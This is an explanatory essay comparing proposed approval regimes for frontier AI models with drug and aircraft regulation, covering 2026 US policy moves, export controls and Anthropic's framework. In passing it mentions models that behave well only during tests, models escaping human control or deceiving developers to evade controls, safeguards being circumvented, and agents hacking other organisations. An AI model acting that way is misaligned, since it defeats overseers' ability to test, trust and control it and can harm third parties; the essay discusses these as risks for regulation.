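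Better measurements would help most. Drug regulators often rely on "surrogate endpoints", early signs that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as a shrinking tumour in place of longer survival. An AI regulator would need them too, because it can't wait for an epidemic to find out whether a model helps terrorists. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices was a reasonable first attempt, but its result was too uncertain for a regulator to rely on.

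A weakness of learning from experience is that the first disaster may be terrible. The elixir killed about a hundred people and led to a law that has protected millions, but nobody can rely on the first AI disaster being that small. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, which may justify stricter rules from the beginning. They don't resolve the tension between starting with strict rules and learning from experience. A regulator can't do much with a veto until it has good tests, but it may not have decades to develop them.

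### Evidence that nobody would otherwise collect

One argument for approval is that it makes companies produce information about their products, even if the regulator never catches a problem. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), published by the AI Now Institute, an American research institute critical of the technology industry, argues that the FDA's example is at least as useful for showing how to do this as for showing how to catch problems. The report builds on the work of the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies are reluctant to pay for a study that might show their product is useless, but they will if they can't sell the product without it.

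The best evidence for this comes from the drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone. After 1962 it had to check whether they worked. By 1984 it had found about 2,225 of roughly 3,400 products effective for at least one use, according to figures in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. About a third still had no proven use 22 years after Congress asked for proof. Some of them may have worked, but their makers had been able to sell them without showing that they did.

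That review also shows why it helps to ask for evidence before a product goes on sale. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from May 2026 on tablets that combine two kinds of hormone, and a few cases are still open. The drugs in those cases may stay on the market until the FDA decides. A company has more reason to supply evidence quickly if it can't sell the drug until it does. Makers of newer drugs have also been slow to supply evidence after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

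AI Now complains that AI policy is all about risk and that almost nobody asks developers to prove their products are useful. The complaint seems right for a program that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants, because a buyer can state what the program is supposed to do. It is much less clear what a general-purpose model would have to be effective at. AI Now accepts that approval suits particular applications better than the underlying models, because no one can list all of a model's uses in advance. For those models it would look to financial regulation instead, and at a minimum require developers to clearly document them and their training data.

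As AI Now rightly stresses, the comparison with medicine has a flaw even for applications. A patient who takes a drug bears the risk and gets the benefit, but when an employer buys software to screen job applicants, the employer gets the benefit and the applicants bear much of the risk. Proof that the software works for the employer may therefore not reassure the applicants it rejects.

The knowledge argument for approval is strong where regulators know what to measure. Otherwise, a developer could produce thousands of pages about the wrong things, and AI Now itself worries about "check-box certification". A government can also get some of the information without a veto by requiring developers to publish their test results, though developers would probably test less thoroughly.

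### What delay costs

The main objection to requiring approval for medicines is that people die while they wait for them. Economists began measuring this harm soon after the 1962 amendments. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the new rules had sharply reduced the number of new drugs, and that patients lost far more in benefits than they saved by not buying useless medicines. Peltzman put the net effect at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. An older Cato Institute article on "drug lag" reports that approvals of innovative drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s, and that the cost of developing a drug rose 10- to 20-fold. The FDA was not responsible for all of this, since Britain also produced fewer new drugs in the 1960s under looser rules.

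In 1992 Congress created a natural experiment by letting the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to speed up its reviews. The median review fell from nearly three years in 1993 to 15 months, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Quantifying High Cost Of Caution May Speed Drug Approval Process*. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. A later critique argues that such estimates badly understate the harm from one withdrawn drug, the painkiller Vioxx, which caused heart attacks.

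These studies are good evidence that slow reviews do harm, but weaker evidence against having reviews, because the FDA kept its veto throughout and got faster mostly because it got more money. That money came from fees paid by drug companies, which AI Now warns give the industry leverage over its regulator.

In 2026, after a White House official compared plans for AI models to drug approval, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, applied the drug lag argument to AI. It cites beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after Europe, a delay estimated to have led to thousands of deaths a year. It attributes such delays to officials' fear of blame and calls the patients who died waiting an "invisible graveyard". The article points out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop while an AI model often lasts only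 10 to 15 months, and that delaying a general-purpose model delays progress in every field that would use it.

The incentive it describes is real and would affect an AI regulator too. The comparison of years with months is less fair, because most of those 10 to 15 years go on laboratory work and trials, and testing a model doesn't involve waiting for patients to recover. But a ten-month review like the FDA's would still be far too slow for AI, since it could take up most of a model's useful life.

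### When would a three-month review pay?

A shorter review might be worth having, depending on the size of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would bring $2 billion a month in benefits beyond those of existing models, so a three-month review costs $6 billion. Suppose also that the review catches half of all dangerous models, and that each one it misses causes a $1 trillion disaster. The average saving is then $500 billion multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous. If that chance is 1.2%, the review saves $6 billion and breaks even, and if the chance is higher, the review is worth having.

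A break-even chance of 1.2% per model is high. If developers released ten models a year that each carried that risk, a trillion-dollar disaster would happen about every eight years. People who think the risk is nearer one in 1,000 should reject this review, unless they also think the disaster would be much larger. For a $10 trillion disaster, the break-even chance falls to 0.12%.

The review will also block some harmless models. Suppose a model that passes would be used for another 12 months, worth $24 billion, before a better one replaced it. If the regulator wrongly blocks 5% of harmless models, the average cost rises by about $1.2 billion, and the break-even chance rises from 1.2% to about 1.4%. If it wrongly blocks 20%, the break-even chance is just over 2%. These mistakes matter even less if the developer can try again three months later.

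Harm that the review can't detect makes a much bigger difference. Suppose four-fifths of the danger comes from thieves who steal the model before release, customers who modify it afterwards, and models that behave well only during tests. If the review still catches half of the remaining fifth, or a tenth of the total, the break-even chance of disaster rises to 6%. A 5% false-alarm rate raises it to about 7%. A review that caught fewer than 0.6% of dangerous models wouldn't be worth a three-month delay even if disaster were otherwise certain.

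The calculation leaves out an important benefit of the review, which is that a developer expecting one may do more safety work beforehand or abandon a dangerous model without submitting it. If approval works on AI companies as Carpenter and Ezell think it works on drug companies, much of its benefit would come from these decisions by developers rather than from the regulator's rejections.

Even so, on these numbers a long review for a few models is better than a long review for all of them. The FDA already makes such distinctions. The maker of a generic drug only has to show that its copy is equivalent to the original, without repeating the clinical trials. An AI regulator could give minor updates a one-week check, which would cost about $0.5 billion on the same assumptions, and keep the three-month review for models with new abilities in hacking or biology. But a chemist can confirm that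 two pills contain the same drug, whereas a small change in training can alter what a model does. The regulator would therefore need a quick and reliable test just to decide which models need the longer review.

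## The United States government's moves toward approving AI models in 2026

In 2026 the United States government began reviewing some frontier models before their release, although Congress had passed no law requiring it. This was a sharp change for President Trump, who had revoked President Biden's order on AI early in his second term and resisted most other controls. The change took about two months and began with a model that was unusually good at hacking.

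### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model could quickly find flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old, and work out how to exploit them. According to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026), Anthropic gave it to only a few partner companies, amid concern that attackers with such a model could strike before defenders could react.

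Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Mythos Preview identified more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in a single month. The UK AI Security Institute also tested it on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. According to the website Corsummit, it was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Attackers can often retry after a failure, and at that success rate, four attempts would give about a three in four chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

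Results like these are much easier to act on than those of the biology trial with novices, because a tester can find out in hours, without a laboratory, whether a program breaks into a computer. The lack of good indicators, which Carpenter and Ezell thought was perhaps the greatest obstacle to an approval system for AI, is therefore less serious for hacking than for most other catastrophic risks.

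Delaying the general release of a hacking model can also reduce the damage it does, if the developer lets defenders use it first and they repair the flaws it finds. Delaying a drug, by contrast, produces better evidence about it but doesn't make it safer. Early access helps only if defenders finish the repairs before a rival builds a similar model, and 10,000 critical flaws would take a lot of work to repair.

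### From drug approval to a voluntary order

In early May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on future AI models. Under such an order, he said, developers would release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, this would require models to be approved before release.

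The government had very few people to do such work. Its main testing unit, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had carried out 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had testing agreements with five leading developers. But Federal News Network cites a think tank's estimate that CAISI had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024. The FDA had more than a thousand vacancies that year.

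Tech Policy Press describes how the administration soon retreated from Hassett's comparison. Trump was due to sign a draft order on May 21 that only invited developers to share their models for up to 90 days, but he rejected even that a few hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes the rejection to concerns from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) gives a different but compatible account, mentioning Trump's own reported worry that the order would hold American companies back against Chinese ones.

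Trump signed a revised version of the order on June 2. It shortened the 90-day period to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Little else had changed, and Sean Cooksey of BGR, a lobbying firm, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but not defeated it.

The signed text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was useless for hacking would not qualify.

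Developers of covered models may give the government access and help it choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The text sets a 30-day period that ends when the trusted partners get the model, with no limit on how long the public might wait after that. Many summaries instead describe a 30-day review before release.

By its own terms, the order also cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal website Just Security points out that Trump could not have lawfully created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute, and the order invokes none. The order also has no provision for what happens if a model does badly. On paper, then, it resembled Biden's 2023 order, except that Biden's made reporting compulsory.

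Tech Policy Press objects that early access for the NSA isn't a safety review, because the agency may learn what a model can do without the public learning anything. The NSA also has its own uses for a model that finds flaws in foreign software. But it probably has more people able to judge such a model than CAISI does. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access.

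### The June export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen may legally count as exporting it.

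Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. The company couldn't tell in real time which of its users were foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which the campaign group Protect Democracy later filed in court, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model.

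The government was concerned that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the weakness was too narrow to justify withdrawing the models. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. Lau and colleagues report that White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could defeat the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, and that security experts said this might be impossible.

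Anthropic has a good point about the guarantee, because a regulator that accepts only perfect safeguards will approve nothing. But to judge whether this weakness was serious, an outsider would need to know how much damage someone could do with it and how easily attackers could have found it. The government published no findings on either.

On June 26, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported weakness. It had also promised to look for and deal with security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments.

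### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an ordinary launch for its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, but in late June two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and announced the limited launch on June 26, but objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration cleared the models for a broad launch about twelve days later.

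In the invented example of a model worth $2 billion a month, a twelve-day delay would cost at most $0.8 billion, compared with $6 billion for a three-month review. The cost of uncertainty is harder to estimate. Anthropic's customers had no warning that a product they relied on would disappear on a Friday evening. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government over what it called an "existential" harm to them.

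The June 2 order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it wouldn't say what the framework contained. An official acknowledged to Axios that the framework was not classified, but said this didn't mean the administration had to "broadcast" it. Only participating companies would get the details (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

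Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single agency is in charge.

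The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is backwards for safety, because review before release matters most when a model can't be recalled afterwards. The exclusion makes more sense politically and legally. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so their developers wouldn't submit them to the NSA, and restrictions on publishing weights face particular constitutional problems.

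Smaller companies complained that they couldn't join a programme whose terms they hadn't seen. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that they would stay out. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) quotes critics who suspected that the government was deciding who got a head start. Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while they carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

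Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework with four agencies and sued them on September 1. The White House had still not published it nine days later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Keeping the benchmark itself secret is easy to defend, because developers who knew the exact test could train a model to do badly on it, and attackers might learn which abilities to look for. Protect Democracy accepts this and asks only for the procedure, the terms and the participants to be made public. Knowing how long a review takes or who can appeal would probably not help attackers.

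### Why critics call it licensing

Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for Lawfare. He makes the argument most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. A licensing authority sets the standard a product must meet, decides who may have it early and determines when it can go on sale. By July the administration had done all three for at least one frontier model. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps add up to one, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. When OpenAI agreed to a "request" two weeks later, it had reason to doubt that it could safely refuse.

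People on the right reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order an involuntary system of preapproval, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it de facto licensing.

The licensing label isn't perfect, because no law made it illegal to release a model without approval. But a company deciding whether to cooperate would care more about the likely consequences of refusing than about whether approval was legally required. One could also argue that two interventions within a month of each other were an emergency response to a new danger, though the framework completed in August was meant to last.

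Drug approval is among the strictest forms of product regulation in the United States, yet it gives drug companies several protections that AI developers lacked in 2026.

| | Drug approval | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute from 1938, strengthened in 1962 | None named for the framework; export control powers for the June directive |
| Criteria | Public standards for safety and effectiveness | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
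| Deadlines | Usually 6 to 10 months for a full review | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; no limit on the wait for public release |
| Reasons | The FDA tells the company what is wrong with its application | Anthropic's letter gave no specific details |
| Appeal | To senior FDA officials, and eventually to a federal court | No appeal in the June 2 order, which creates no enforceable rights |

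Companies had particular difficulty appealing government restrictions. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, although a company can still argue that a decision was unconstitutional. OpenAI had even less to appeal because it had formally agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) makes this comparison for the Cato Institute, usually among the FDA's harshest critics. Londoño still thinks drug-style approval would be a bad way to govern AI. But the FDA has to decide on technical grounds under powers Congress defined, so companies can roughly predict what it will do and challenge it when it makes mistakes.

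Londoño also argues that companies which don't submit to testing will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case is weak evidence for this because, by Londoño's account, the company claimed that it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. If that is right, cooperating did not protect Anthropic. A formal licence restricts the government as well as the company, because the government normally has to follow a set procedure to revoke it.

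The informal approach had the large advantage of speed. Congress had passed nothing in the two months since the Mythos announcement, and an agency can take years to write a regulation. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, a directive that worked within hours would have been very valuable. The need for speed is a good argument for an emergency power, but not for withholding the reasons for using it once the emergency is over.

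### Political retaliation

Since February, the Defense Department had been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* therefore suggests that the export controls had more to do with hurting a company the administration disliked than with fear of the model.

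There is some evidence against this. The administration also restricted OpenAI, which had signed a Defense Department contract for classified work, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but nobody outside the government can check whether it was legitimate. If the government had published its reasons in both cases, people could compare them to see whether it had treated the two companies alike.

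Conner gives a hypothetical example of abuse in which the administration, shortly before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and rejects its Democratic counterpart. A president could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested. Neither is known to have happened, but this system lacks the rules that would prevent such abuses in a formal one.

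### Is a model speech?

The constitutional objection is that requiring approval for a model amounts to a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before anyone can hear it. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to nearly any other limit on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed this would damage national security.

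Lawyers who apply this to AI usually begin with computer code. In the 1990s, American export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The ruling is therefore not binding, though the facts of the case closely resemble those of June 2026.

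Applied to AI, the argument is that developers choose how a model answers, much as an editor chooses what to print, and that millions of people use models to write and to find information, so a government that can block a model can block all of this at once. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, adds that officials can extract concessions from a company that needs their approval to earn revenue. They might begin with requests about security and later make requests about what the model may say. This is plausible, since the administration has already issued an order against what it calls "woke AI".

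The strongest reply is that the government is regulating what a model does, whatever text it produces. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers can't defend the act as free expression, and using a program to break in automatically doesn't change that. A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in 2001, when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the code was speech but held that the government could restrict what the code did when someone ran it. Even the 1999 ruling applied only to source code, which programmers read, and no one can read a model's billions of parameters that way.

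This reply seems right for a narrow test of hacking ability, but it is much weaker when the criteria are secret, because a court can't easily tell whether officials blocked a model for its hacking ability or for its opinions. The existing system is therefore more vulnerable to the First Amendment argument than a well-drafted licensing law would be. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in 1965, when it held that a state board could license films only if it decided quickly and went to court itself to justify a ban. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for model weights (another name for the parameters) should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

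Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate because their developers have a stronger claim to free-speech protection. Posting weights online for anyone to study looks more like publishing than selling access to a service does. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

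### The MONITOR Act

Conner and Londoño disagree about how tightly the government should regulate AI, but both want Congress to write the rules. House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick on June 18 to explain the legal authority and technical criteria behind the export controls. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has since proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

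A statute would give approval the legal basis it now lacks. It would probably also require the agency to explain any refusal and let the applicant challenge it in court, since those are the normal rules for federal agencies unless Congress provides otherwise. But requiring approval for every advanced model would also bring the harms from delay that critics of the FDA complain about, and those harms would no longer be limited to the models that happened to worry an official.

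Congress would find it harder to keep politics out of model approvals. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overturning 90 years of precedent. The Commerce Department already answers to the president. Congress could require a regulator inside the department to publish its criteria and defend its decisions in court, but the regulator's leaders would still know that the president could fire them.

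The MONITOR Act was one of three major proposals before Congress to regulate frontier AI, and none of them had become law by December 4, 2026. If the MONITOR Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Schiff will have to reintroduce it.

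## Aircraft certification as a model for AI

Congress could also draw on aviation regulation. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether a new type of airliner may carry passengers in the United States. An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, but passengers very rarely die in crashes. One well-known failure was the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved after letting Boeing do much of the checking.

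### How an airliner gets permission to fly

A company that wants to sell a new airliner first needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's finding that the design meets its safety standards. Early in the process, the company and the agency agree on which standards apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. Certifying a new airliner usually takes five to nine years.

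Engineers work out the greatest load an aircraft's wings should ever meet in service, and to be certified, the wings must hold one and a half times that load for three seconds. When Airbus bent an A380's wings upwards in a 2006 test, one broke slightly short of the required load, and Airbus strengthened the design.

Other failures are too rare to test for directly. The FAA wants any failure that would destroy the aircraft to have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup fails equally often, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation works only if no single cause can disable both pumps, so engineers spend a lot of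 effort looking for such causes.

A type certificate covers an aircraft's design. To mass-produce the aircraft, the manufacturer normally also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA checks that the factory can consistently build aircraft that match the design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. The fault was in production rather than design, because Boeing's workers had left out four bolts.

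The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change an aircraft. The agency issues such directives when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design. Airlines can't legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply.

The FAA relies on reports to know when a directive is necessary. Manufacturers must report certain defects within 24 hours of establishing that one occurred, even if nobody was hurt. Airlines also report mechanical problems, and pilots can report their own mistakes through a confidential system run by NASA, usually without punishment if the mistake was unintentional.

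The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It can only make recommendations, but it can blame the FAA because it is independent of it. Courts may not admit its accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, which helps the board concentrate on causes.

In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight. Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings. The risk fell to one in 2.7 million between 1998 and 2007, and to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, which made flying about 39 times safer than in the first period. Regulation doesn't explain all of this improvement, because engines, radar and flight simulators also got better. But the same types of aircraft have much worse safety records in some countries than in others, which suggests that maintenance,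 training and supervision also matter.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing sought approval for the 737 MAX by amending a type certificate from 1967 instead of applying for a new one, so the review concentrated on what had changed. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, and Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as originally planned. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them at a time.

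In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, even though the agency's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 more people. The FAA grounded the aircraft after China and the European Union had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

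The FAA had left most of the certification work to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf. According to the US transport department's inspector general, the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification plans at the start and 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported undue pressure. Because two Boeing pilots deceived the FAA about MCAS, as the company admitted in 2021, American pilots' manuals didn't mention the system.

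The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the certification work itself. Congress kept delegation but tightened it, for example by having the FAA approve the individual manufacturer employees who do the work. An AI regulator would start with far less capacity, since CAISI, the US government's AI testing unit, had about 30 staff in 2026. The regulator would have to rely on experts employed by others, and the 737 MAX case suggests that who pays them matters a great deal.

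The MAX is also a warning about modified products. Regulators save time by checking only what has changed, but the dangerous change on the MAX was a small piece of software in a familiar aircraft. That software became more dangerous after the first safety assessment. The warning is relevant to AI because developers update models far more often than Boeing updates airliners.

### Amodei's comparison

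In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei begins by explaining why Anthropic had not asked for this kind of regulation earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company could foresee biological weapons and misbehaving models but not the exact form the risks would take. A law written then might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this in its own voluntary rules, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort. It therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety practices.

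Amodei thinks that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software flaws, has made the risks of AI definite enough to regulate. He now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He wants mandatory testing by a qualified third party, and writes that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" if it doesn't meet high standards. He also says that the most powerful systems may soon be more like weaponizable nuclear material, and that these measures wouldn't be enough if so.

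The comparison shows that AI is the kind of thing governments regulate, which few people would deny after Mythos, but it doesn't show how to regulate AI, because governments regulate cars and aircraft very differently. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the government mostly checks afterwards and orders recalls. Amodei also complains later in the essay that drugs, his third example, take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he asks for faster approval of medicines that AI helps to discover.

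Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic published a more detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), with the essay. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as developers that would be covered.

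The financial test exempts small companies, but it is a poor measure of danger. A developer that earned $400 million and spent $900 million on research would be exempt no matter how capable its model was. Aviation regulators set simpler standards for small aircraft, but a company selling a factory-built four-seater normally still needs a type certificate. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

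The duties concern four risks: models that help people make biological weapons, models that carry out cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and models that automate research in ways that could make the other three worse. An example of the fourth is a model speeding up the design of a more dangerous successor. This scope is broader than that of the June executive order, which covered only hacking, and far narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk.

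A covered developer would have to:

- follow a published safety framework and certify each year that it has complied
- publish test results when it gives the public a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of the four areas, or that has weaker safeguards
- publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months
- protect its models from thieves and from its own staff, and regularly hire or assign people to try to break in.

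Within six months of the law's enactment, the developer would also have to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review that includes any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Unlike Boeing's authorised employees, who depended on Boeing for their pay, the evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer. Anthropic worries that companies would shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

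Developers would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, compared with 24 hours for an aircraft manufacturer. The definition is also narrow. It covers theft of or malicious tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026, nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in this way. An aviation regulator would want a report of a near miss that serious whether or not anyone had lied. The framework's duties for developers also include no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, so the agency that supervised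 a developer might have to judge its own supervision.

### When may the government stop a model?

The framework offers lawmakers several options for enforcement, and Anthropic is noticeably less sure of this part than of the rest. In the main option, an agency could act against a developer after finding one of four violations:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required test results, risk reports or outside evaluations.
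2. The evaluator wasn't qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models already deployed.

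The framework is closer to an airworthiness directive than to a type certificate, because the agency has to act first. Boeing can't deliver an airliner until the FAA approves it, but a developer under the framework could release a model unless the agency had found a violation and obtained a remedy. A company with a clean record could therefore release its most dangerous model yet, and the agency could respond only afterward.

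Anthropic also proposes limits on the agency, which might have to sue for any remedy and would have to treat equally capable models alike. It could act only on the four violations, never on its own assessment of the risk, a limit the framework calls "cabined discretion". If the developer and a properly qualified evaluator agreed that a model was safe, the agency couldn't stop it, even if government scientists had good evidence that it was unsafe. The FAA can ground a fleet on its own judgment, and critics said it grounded the MAX too late.

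On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court.

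| | Amodei's essay | Advanced AI Framework | October bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | It fails high standards of safety, or poses unacceptable risks in one of four areas | One of four listed violations | A foreseeable and imminent risk above a set number of casualties or amount of damage |
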